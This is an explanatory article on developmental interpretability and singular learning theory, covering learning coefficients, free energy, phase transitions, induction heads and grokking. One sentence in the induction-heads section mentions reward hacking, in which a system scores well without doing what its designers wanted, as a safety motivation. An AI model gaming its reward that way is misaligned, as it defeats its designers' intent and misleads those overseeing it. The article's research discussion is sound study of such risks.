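# Developmental Interpretability: Its Origins and Research Agenda

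## What is developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, as a way to understand the trained network. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) introduced it as a research agenda in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The agenda takes its mathematics from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of statistical learning that Sumio Watanabe founded. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for the general shift from analyzing finished language models to studying the training process.

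### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes text, split into words and fragments of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The parameters are random at first, so the predictions are useless. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good.

For this there has to be a score. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

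loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. Assigning the correct token a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and assigning it a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of about 4.6. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 5,000 has a loss of about 8.5. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

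Gradient descent lowers that average in small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of parameters, ∇L(w) the list of slopes and η the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of text, so the procedure is called *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD). Engineers choose the data, the step size and the layout of the network, but they don't specify what the model learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

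If a model had only two parameters, one could plot the loss as the height of the ground above a map, and training would be a walk downhill into a valley. Even a tiny language model, with three million parameters, has too many to plot this way, but the same geometry applies, and researchers call it the loss landscape. SLT mostly studies the landscape's degeneracy, meaning that around many parameter settings there are directions in which one can move with little or no change in the loss. The theory measures degeneracy with a number called the learning coefficient.

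A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's parameters at one moment of training. Developmental work depends on checkpoints because they let researchers run a test devised for a finished network on the same network at earlier steps, such as step 1,000 or step 10,000. Some public model families, such as Pythia, include intermediate checkpoints, so people outside the organisations that train large models can do this too.

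### What researchers look for in a finished network

Developmental interpretability took its inspiration from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. A single neuron, the smallest unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept and change the model's behaviour when manipulated. They also look for circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation.

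A standard example is the induction head. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

The trick takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes information about the previous token into each position, so the position holding "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. The later head (the induction head proper) starts from the current token, "cat", attends to the position marked as following a "cat", and copies that position's token, "sat", into the prediction. The rule "A B … A, therefore B" works for any A and B, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, test for such heads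 on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised knowledge of English can't help.

They also removed these heads from small models and measured the effect on in-context learning, which here means that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more context. In models built only from attention layers, removing the heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. For large models, their evidence is correlational.

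### Reading a network through its history

All of that can be learned from the last checkpoint, but by comparing many checkpoints, Olsson and colleagues also found that induction heads appear abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Before this window, models predicted the 500th token of a text less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. Afterwards, the gap stayed at about 0.4 nats. The loss curve has a visible bump at the same place. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models became better during this window at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", since both earlier instances of "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley". One would expect this kind of mistake from a mechanism that predicts that earlier sequences will repeat.

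Then they altered the architecture so that the circuit, which normally needs two layers, could form in one. One-layer models, which otherwise never acquire much in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This evidence concerns what happens when the circuit becomes able to form, so dissecting the final network could not have supplied it. It still falls short of proof for large models. The team had only 15 snapshots from the training of these models, and a more general change, such as layers starting to work in combination, might have produced both the heads and the improvement.

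Developmental interpretability generalises from cases like this one. Its central idea is that a network may be easier to understand through the order in which its parts formed. In the founding post, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) hoped that understanding each transition, and combining what was learned across the whole of training, would give a new view of the final model.

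Developmental interpretability is appealing partly because a network contains fewer mechanisms early in training. Researchers who follow its development can study new mechanisms a few at a time, having already accounted for the older ones. For example, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a language model of about three million parameters through training. The model first learned to predict from the current token alone, then from common short phrases, and then formed the two kinds of attention head that make up the induction circuit.

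A network's training history can also help show what a part is for. Naomi Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, pointed out that a trained network may contain leftovers that did something early in training but do nothing now, much like the human tailbone. Someone who sees only the finished network can easily mistake a leftover for a working part. Saphra's example came from text classifiers that a team had trained from different random seeds. The finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently, but models in one cluster might simply have needed more training to reach the other. Checkpoints showed that some runs got stuck in the first cluster, while others moved on to the second.

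Saphra stated two of the limits to this approach: many simple claims about a network don't require studying its history, and claims about causes require experiments. Networks also keep changing. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which an algorithm persisted while the components carrying it out changed, and in which induction heads turned into another kind of head. A record of when each structure formed is therefore not a reliable guide to what the final network contains.

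### The comparison with biology

The "developmental" in the name alludes to developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by how it develops from an embryo. In the founding post, Hoogland and colleagues used the comparison to argue that findings about neural networks could generalize. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way, and biology would hardly be possible if they didn't. If separately trained networks also develop the same internal parts, then findings about one network apply to the others.

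Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took the parallel further. They treat short sequences of tokens as the counterparts of cells. In place of gene expression they use susceptibilities, which measure how a component of the network responds to a small change in the data. Each sequence has 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head, and a standard plotting method reduces these 16 dimensions to a picture. Pictures from successive checkpoints show a long, thin body that gradually develops stripes, each made up of one type of token. Repeated sequences separate from the others as the induction circuit forms. An unexpected "fin" of spaces and line breaks led the team to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces.

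But the fin is a feature of a plot, and the plotting method is known to distort overall shape, so the team kept to large-scale patterns. The more important difference is that an embryo inherits a genome that natural selection has shaped to build that kind of body, whereas a network starts from random numbers. Any regularity in the network's growth has to come from the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Wang and colleagues saw much the same pattern in four training runs, which is encouraging, but all four used the same architecture and source of text. Hoogland and colleagues expressly decline to claim that other transformers go through the same stages as the three-million-parameter model.

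Saphra prefers to compare training to evolution rather than embryonic growth. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, a play on a famous remark about evolution. Evolution changes populations over generations, while an embryo is a single growing body, so the two analogies imply different views of what kind of process training is.

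One part of the comparison with biology goes beyond analogy. The biologist Conrad Waddington and the mathematician René Thom described development as movement over a landscape, and in the mathematics of such landscapes, degenerate geometry can produce change in stages. This mathematics applies to any system that meets its assumptions, living or not. Networks also have one practical advantage over organisms as subjects of study, because a researcher can restart the same network from a checkpoint as often as necessary, changing one thing each time.

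### What counts as structure

The founding post left open whether the thing that forms during training is a circuit "or something else entirely". It can't be the architecture, since an untrained transformer has the same layers and heads as a trained one. Good behaviour isn't enough to identify it either. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) stresses that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

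A researcher can often train a simple decoder to read a fact off a network's internal activity, whether or not the network uses that fact. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) distinguishes between a model's output, the information a decoder can recover from the model, and the computation the model performs. It warns that measuring the first two is not enough to determine the third.

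The strictest usable standard is the circuit, a set of identifiable components that do a nameable job and whose removal disrupts that job. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a clear example in a minimal model whose training can be described by changes in 19 numbers. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head. When the experimenters allowed only those three to change, the head emerged as before, if anything slightly faster.

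This is rarely possible in large networks, so Wang and colleagues use a statistical definition borrowed from physics and biology. Researchers expose the system to many stimuli, record its responses, and look for groups of components whose responses rise and fall together. Biologists find modules of genes by the same method. Nobody has to guess the algorithm beforehand, but varying together is only a sign of working together ("guilt by association", in the paper's phrase), so someone still has to check that the components do work together.

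### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who talk about developmental interpretability may be making any of three claims: that structure forms in stages, that SLT explains the stages, or that knowing about them helps make AI safe. Any one of these could be true without the others. In its first progress report, Timaeus, a research organisation that began work on the programme in 2023, listed whether structure forms in phase transitions and whether SLT is useful in deep learning as distinct uncertainties, and described its alignment mission separately from both.

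The claim that structure forms in stages is about what one observes when measuring a network over training. Even in this context, the term "phase transition" is ambiguous. A reader of the Timaeus launch announcement asked people who use it to say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise about mechanism. These differ because a sharp curve can have gradual causes. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became induction-like, and only their combined effect looked sudden.

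The claim that SLT explains why the stages occur needs further support, because most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data come in. In SLT, a phase transition is a shift of that distribution from one region of the landscape to another. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single parameter setting. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the programme's approach as modelling training as if it were Bayesian, deriving predictions from SLT, and testing them on networks trained in the ordinary way. If the predictions failed, the stages would still exist, and another theory might explain them. Conversely, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the founding post, thought that SLT might explain how networks generalise even if phase transitions turn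 out not to matter.

Hoogland's stated aim was to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the post that sudden changes deserve the attention because anyone can extrapolate from gradual ones. That is reasonable, but the safety claim also requires warnings that come in time and concern something dangerous. According to Barez and colleagues, by late 2026 researchers using SLT's measures had matched transitions to known events after training but had not yet predicted one beforehand.

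Researchers can also pursue safety through training without a theory of stages. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) call for a science that can predict how a training run will turn out, correct it midway and eventually design it, and their argument doesn't depend on SLT. One group has already trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons, and the models did not acquire the knowledge the group was trying to keep out.

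## What does singular learning theory say about how networks learn?

Singular learning theory (SLT) describes learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Much of classical statistics assumes that this doesn't happen, and its formulas break down when it does. Watanabe derived formulas that still hold and set them out in the 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. They imply that a learner can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex one as data accumulate. Developmental interpretability got its idea of a stage from that result.

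### Why neural networks are singular

A model that predicts a number y from a number x by the rule y = a·b·x has two parameters, but its predictions depend only on their product. If the true slope is 6, any setting with ab = 6 is perfect, such as a = 2, b = 3 or a = −4, b = −1.5. These settings form a smooth curve, and moving along it doesn't change the predictions. If the true slope is 0, a setting is perfect whenever a = 0 or b = 0, which gives two lines that cross at the origin. The origin is a singularity because the lines never look like a single smooth line there, however far one zooms in.

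Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a nonzero rate. Formally, the second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures those rates, must be positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. For example, the model y = a·b·x, with parameters a and b, fails both conditions.

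Neural networks also fail these conditions. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* for networks of ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If all the weights coming into such a neuron are doubled, along with its bias (a constant added to its input), and the weights going out are halved, the network still computes the same function. This degeneracy is present at every parameter setting except the trivial ones where all the hidden neurons' incoming weights and biases are zero. Degeneracy can also have other sources. For example, if a neuron never activates on any input, its incoming weights can change a lot without affecting the output.

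The practical damage shows up when one tries to measure a model's complexity by counting parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for comparing models, gives a model with d parameters the score

nL + (d/2) log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss at the best setting. Lower scores are better, and the second term is a penalty for complexity. Consider a language model with three million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and count each of a million tokens as one example. The penalty is about 21 million. Guessing uniformly at random gives a total loss of only 8.5 million, so BIC would rank any such network below random guessing.

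Murfet and colleagues trace the error to a step in the derivation of BIC. That step assumes the landscape around the best setting curves upward in every direction, like a bowl, and divides by a measure of the overall curvature. If even one direction is flat, that measure is zero and the division is undefined. Watanabe's corrected score replaces d/2 with a number called the learning coefficient, λ.

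### The learning coefficient

Start from a parameter setting w* at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape. Allow a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume. The learning coefficient is the exponent in that relationship:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

With one parameter, the "volume" is a width. Suppose the loss is w² and the tolerance is 0.0001. Then w can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, a width of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a width of 0.2. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first width falls to 0.0002, a hundredth of what it was, while the second falls to 0.02, a tenth. For a tolerance of ε, the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), so the coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. The more degenerate valley, w⁴, has the lower coefficient because its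 width shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls.

When the loss is a sum of terms, one per parameter, the coefficient is the sum of their contributions. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. A regular model has d quadratic directions, so its coefficient is d/2, which is why BIC works for regular models. Hoogland and colleagues give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, whose coefficient is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, whereas a parameter count would give 3/2. The model y = a·b·x has two parameters but a coefficient of 1/2, half of what a parameter count would give.

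The coefficient measures how fast a valley's width shrinks as the tolerance falls, not how wide the valley is. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a loss of 100w² leaves a width of only 0.002, a tenth of the width that w² leaves. But both widths shrink at the same rate as the tolerance falls, so both losses have a coefficient of 1/2. Curvature affects only the constant c. This separates SLT from older work on "flat minima", which mostly measured curvature. Curvature can't distinguish w⁴ from a direction that has no effect on the loss, because both have zero curvature at the bottom of the valley.

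Watanabe's coefficient describes a model's whole parameter space. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one setting, giving the local learning coefficient (LLC). They also interpret the LLC as an amount of information. Once the tolerance is small, specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits each time the tolerance is halved. The full volume law has an extra factor, (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For most purposes one can take m to be 1, but it is 2 at the crossing point of the a·b·x model because there is slightly more room where the two lines meet.

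The LLC does not change if one relabels the parameters smoothly, so two versions of the same model that differ only in how someone wrote them down have the same complexity. It does depend on the architecture, however, and "simple" here means simple for a particular model to express. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has one parameter between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x)

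Let f₁ be a simple function, such as returning the input unchanged, and f₂ a huge table of random values. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where the coefficient is 1/2. It computes f₂ at w = 0, where the loss rises only as w¹⁶ and the coefficient is 1/16. By SLT's measure, the random table is the simpler solution for this model. Lau and colleagues think real networks are unlikely to behave this way, since their parameters work more like source code than like a dial between two fixed functions, but nobody has proved this.

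Exact coefficients are hard to find. The general method uses a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, which guarantees that some change of coordinates turns the loss into a product of powers. One can then read off λ, but finding the right coordinates for a large network is hopeless in practice. Murfet and colleagues therefore used sampling to estimate the coefficient of a ReLU network with 21 parameters, and got between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on the function it had to learn. Without any degeneracy, the coefficient would be half the parameter count, or 10.5. In one of these cases, accounting only for the doubling-and-halving symmetry would lower this to 8. The estimate rose slightly as the target function became more complicated, as the theory predicts. But the team had no exact value to compare it with, and a sampler that explored poorly could also produce estimates this far below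 8.

### The free energy of a region

The coefficient matters for learning because it determines how much probability a Bayesian learner gives to each part of the landscape. The learner starts with a prior, φ(w), which assigns a weight to every parameter setting w. After n examples, it multiplies each weight by exp(−nL(w)), the probability of the data under w. It then rescales the new weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

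To compare two regions of the landscape, add up the weight in each. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of that total:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior probability, and the difference between two regions' free energies is the logarithm of their posterior odds.

One can see roughly how F depends on n without the full proof. Compared with the best setting in the region, a setting whose loss is higher by ε has its weight reduced by a factor of exp(−nε). If ε is 1/n, this factor is about 0.37. If ε is 10/n, it is about 0.00005. Nearly all the weight therefore comes from settings within a few multiples of 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, these occupy a volume of about c·n^(−λ). The total weight is thus about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ) times a constant, where L is now the lowest loss in the region. Taking the negative logarithm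 gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The omitted terms are a constant, which depends partly on the prior, and a multiple of log log n when the multiplicity is above 1.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. The complexity penalty arises automatically because a region where good settings are rare starts with little weight.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same term from data compression. Suppose one person sends a dataset to another by first stating a parameter setting and then encoding the data with the resulting model. Stating the setting more precisely makes that part of the message longer but the encoded data shorter. The best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n, since n examples aren't enough to justify a finer one. At that precision, the description of the setting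 has length λ log n to leading order.

The formula also explains the "that's good" in the title of Murfet and colleagues' paper. A Bayesian learner's expected error on the next example, beyond what is unavoidable, equals the increase in expected free energy from that example. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n with each new example, this error is about λ/n. Other things being equal, a learner with λ = 50 needs half as much data as one with λ = 100 to reach the same error, however many parameters each has. This holds when some setting of the model's parameters fits the truth exactly and the learner averages its predictions over the posterior. If the learner instead predicts from a single best-fitting setting, the error also falls as 1/n, but the constant is generally larger than λ.

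### When a complex solution overtakes a simple one

In the free energy formula, the loss term grows in proportion to n while the complexity term grows only as log n. A less complex region can therefore have the lower free energy when there is little data, even if its loss is higher, but with enough data the region with the lower loss always has the lower free energy.

Suppose the landscape contains two regions. The complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a learning coefficient higher by 10. Its free energy minus that of the simple solution is

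10 log n − 0.01n

and the two are equal when n / log n = 1,000. With natural logarithms, this happens at n ≈ 9,100.

| Examples (n) | Advantage from lower loss | Cost of higher λ | Region with more of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 69.1 | Simple |
| 8,000 | 80.0 | 89.9 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | Complex |
| 20,000 | 200.0 | 99.0 | Complex |

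These differences are logarithms of odds, so the switch is sharp. At 8,000 examples the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 10,000 they are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex one. This switch is a phase transition in SLT's sense. Both solutions were in the landscape from the start, and each keeps the same loss and coefficient as the amount of data grows.

The shift can also go in only one direction, at least when considering only the leading terms. If one region had both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, the posterior would favor it at every n and no shift would occur. As data accumulate, the posterior should therefore move to solutions with lower loss and higher complexity.

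Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested such a prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two, and is trained to reconstruct all six. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The coefficients of two such solutions are known exactly, which is rare. A pentagon encodes five inputs and leaves out the sixth, with a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7. A hexagon encodes all six, with a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5.

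With these values, and a constant of about 2.75 for the prior's bias towards small parameters, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the actual posterior at many values of n, with ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by shape. The hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 examples.

This is good evidence that an asymptotic formula can work with a modest amount of data, though it comes from a very small network. It also shows that the constant can matter, since without it the predicted switch would come at about 445 examples. For large networks, researchers don't know the constants or the exact coefficients, so they can't yet calculate in advance when a transition should occur.

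### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

What researchers can do is estimate the LLC at a given checkpoint. Lau and colleagues' estimator is

LLC estimate = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) ), with β = 1/log n

Here w* is the checkpoint's parameter setting, L is the loss on the training data, and E[L(w)] is the average loss over settings sampled at random near the checkpoint. In physics terms, β is an inverse temperature, so a smaller β gives a hotter distribution that spreads further from the minimum.

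The method is to perturb the parameters and measure how much the loss rises. In a degenerate valley, much of the perturbation is in directions that barely affect the loss, so the average rise is small. The exact relation follows from the volume law. If a setting with excess loss ε has weight exp(−nβε), and the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, then the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. For a loss of w², the average excess is 1/(2nβ), which gives the same 1/2 found earlier from the widths. For w⁴, it is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

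The choice β = 1/log n comes from a result that Watanabe published in 2013. At that temperature, the average of nL(w) matches the free energy, nL + λ log n, in its leading terms. The random error in the estimate, which depends on the particular dataset, also disappears slowly as n grows, whereas at β = 1 it would remain however large n became.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

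Δw = (s/2) [ −nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w) ] + noise

where s is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance s. The procedure is as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint and record its loss, L(w*).
2. Take a random batch of training data and compute the slope of the loss, ∇L(w), at the current setting.
3. Move the parameters slightly downhill, pull them slightly back towards the checkpoint with strength γ, and add the noise.
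4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss each time.
5. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing, and average the rest to get E[L(w)].
6. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.

For example, with a million training examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the checkpoint's loss is 3.000 and the samples' average loss is 3.005, the estimate is about 360.

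The pull towards the checkpoint makes the measurement local. If it is too weak, the parameters can move to a region of lower loss and the estimate may come out negative, but if it is too strong, it hides the shape of the loss landscape. The step size also needs care, because the sampler doesn't move far enough to register the true spread when steps are too small, and its values diverge when they are too large.

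The method therefore takes a lot of computation, but a manageable amount. For their three-million-parameter language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, about 200 hours of computation on one high-end graphics processor. They also sampled at a much higher temperature than the theory prescribes, because the prescribed temperature requires very small steps on large datasets. The resulting figures are more useful for comparing checkpoints than as absolute values.

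### How well the estimator works

Exact coefficients are available for one family of sizeable networks, deep linear networks. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so the function it computes is trivial, but its parameters have the same kind of redundancy as those of a·b·x. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and their estimates followed the exact values closely across the whole range.

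Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, pointed out a weakness in that test. Its exact value was the lowest coefficient among all the network's perfect settings, which is only a lower bound for the particular setting being tested. They found a way to generate settings whose own coefficients are known, and used them to compare five samplers. Each sampler could get the right answer on average at some step size. But many plain SGLD runs failed numerically at the step sizes that gave accurate averages, and plain SGLD tended to underestimate the coefficient at the most degenerate settings. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adapts its step size to each parameter, did best overall. It also fails obviously when its steps are too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible wrong number.

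It is unclear why the samplers work. Under the theory's assumptions, the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n if the samples come from the right distribution. Existing proofs that SGLD reaches that distribution require that the slope of the loss not grow too quickly away from a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this condition, and other networks probably do too.

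There are no exact LLC values for transformers, so the support has to be indirect. Urdshals and colleagues compared LLC estimates with compressibility for Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The parameters of a complex solution should tolerate less rounding, and models with higher estimates did tend to be harder to compress. When the researchers compressed models by storing each parameter with fewer digits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

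Developmental work faces a further difficulty, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the sampler was pulled strongly enough towards the checkpoint, although one would expect it to move downhill instead. They suggest that the procedure may be measuring a different landscape, in which the checkpoint is at a minimum, but they leave this as an open problem.

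### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

All the theorems here concern Bayesian learning in the limit of large n, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. Lau and colleagues say the LLC's role in determining which solutions a learner favours is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent.

Phase transitions in Bayesian learning happen as the number of examples grows, whereas those in training happen as the number of steps grows, often on a fixed dataset. The posterior can also shift between distant regions without passing through those in between, while gradient descent has to pass through them and may meet a ridge it can't cross. For example, in Chen and colleagues' network, gradient descent made sudden moves between polygons, generally towards lower loss and higher estimated complexity, but they never saw it make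 the pentagon-to-hexagon switch that they had confirmed in the posterior.

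## How did the programme arise?

Developmental interpretability began in the first half of 2023, when a few people interested in AI alignment combined two kinds of research that had previously had little contact. Mathematicians in Melbourne were applying Watanabe's statistics to deep learning to find out why large networks generalise. Interpretability researchers, who were studying the internal parts of trained networks, had noticed that some of these parts formed suddenly during training.

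### Watanabe's theory reaches deep learning

Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed SLT well before deep learning became widespread. The early papers that Lau and colleagues cite include "Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines" (2001), where "nonidentifiable" means that several parameter settings give the same function. In 2005 Watanabe and Miki Aoyagi worked out, with considerable effort, exact learning coefficients for some small networks. "Almost All Learning Machines are Singular" appeared in 2007, and the book followed in 2009.

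When Murfet and colleagues published their paper in October 2020, researchers had known for close to twenty years that neural networks are singular, but few people in deep learning had taken up singular learning theory. This was probably partly because understanding the theory requires Bayesian statistics, empirical process theory and algebraic geometry.

Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and their four co-authors, all at the University of Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics, called their paper an invitation to singular learning theory (SLT). They hoped the theory would explain why large networks generalise. Such a network can fit randomly assigned labels, so by the usual measures of capacity it could memorise its training data and learn nothing else. In practice, these networks do well on new data. SLT suggests that this is because their effective number of parameters is far lower than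 the nominal one.

The team also tested the prediction that averaging over the posterior works better than using the single best-fitting setting. They trained small networks normally, froze the early layers, and sampled only the last two layers from the posterior. Averaging over these samples lowered the constant in front of 1/n in the error by 9% to 58% across four network designs. The standard approximation, which treats the minimum as a bowl, failed completely on the same two layers.

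The paper's main claims concern counting parameters, making predictions, and the complexity of the function to be learned, not phase transitions. Its open problems are closer to later work. Murfet and colleagues wanted to know how stochastic gradient descent relates to the posterior, how to estimate the learning coefficient of a large network, and what happens when no parameter setting fits the truth exactly.

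### Phase transitions in Melbourne

Liam Carroll, a master's student at Melbourne, studied phase transitions in a 2021 thesis. Chen and colleagues, including Murfet and Wei, cite it for a kind of transition that occurs as the experimenter gradually changes the prior or the function the network has to learn, while the number of examples stays fixed.

The free energy formula shows why a slight change in the task can also cause a sudden switch between solutions. Suppose two solutions have learning coefficients that differ by 1.5, and n is 1,000. Leaving aside the constant terms, the posterior gives more weight to the simpler solution until its loss exceeds the other's by 1.5 × log(1,000)/1,000, or about 0.0104. If the gap is 0.005 below this threshold, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution, and if it is 0.005 above, they are about 150 to 1 against.

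This gave the Melbourne group a precise definition of a transition, but only for an idealised learner. Others were reporting transitions in real training runs, and nobody had a comparable definition for those.

### Induction heads

The best-known of these reports, by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, appeared in March 2022 and dealt with induction heads. The group turned to training history partly because they could explain attention-only models with one or two layers almost completely, but had no way to do the same for large models. So they built an indirect case, and compared themselves to neuroscientists who learn what a part of the brain does by watching it develop or by studying patients with an injury to it.

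"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and included more than 50,000 tests that each removed a single attention head. The window in which induction heads formed stood out on every measure the researchers tried. It was the only time the loss curve stopped bending smoothly, and more than 75% of the models' eventual in-context learning appeared then. The researchers also reduced each checkpoint's losses on 10,000 particular tokens to a point in two dimensions, and traced each training run as a path through these points. The paths turned sharply in the same window, except in one-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads.

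The evidence that the change was sudden is much better for the small models than for the large ones. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model's run, and the change came somewhere between 1 and 3 billion tokens into a run of about 10 billion. For the large models, they saved a snapshot each time the number of steps doubled, so four of the six have only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The small-model evidence has a minor confound, because the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues didn't think the schedule explained the change.

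The heads themselves clearly exist. Adam Scherlis, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found them in two-layer models and replaced the earlier head's attention with an idealised version that always looks one token back. This recovered 99% of the performance that would be lost by removing the head. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available model families.

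Olsson and colleagues thought the transition mattered for safety, because if capabilities can form abruptly, so can undesired behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They suggested that studying one transition closely might teach researchers how to handle others. They also hoped the transition could serve as a "Rosetta stone" between the study of circuits and the study of learning as a whole, because it was visible both in individual heads and in the overall loss. They supposed that it must correspond to some very large feature of the loss landscape, but called their thoughts on this superficial. SLT is a theory of how such features affect learning, so people who knew it naturally took an interest.

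Later work has partly explained the suddenness without SLT. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the jump, by holding chosen parts of a network's internal activity fixed throughout training. One would expect a jump if each subcircuit is of little use without the others. In the minimal model of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the time until the head emerges can be calculated, and it grows with the square of the context length.

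### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data, and much later in training it does well on new data too. Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022, and Olsson and colleagues cited it as the closest parallel to their own finding.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed one case in detail. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

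The finished network treats addition as rotation. It places each number on a circle, combines the two rotations, and scores every candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

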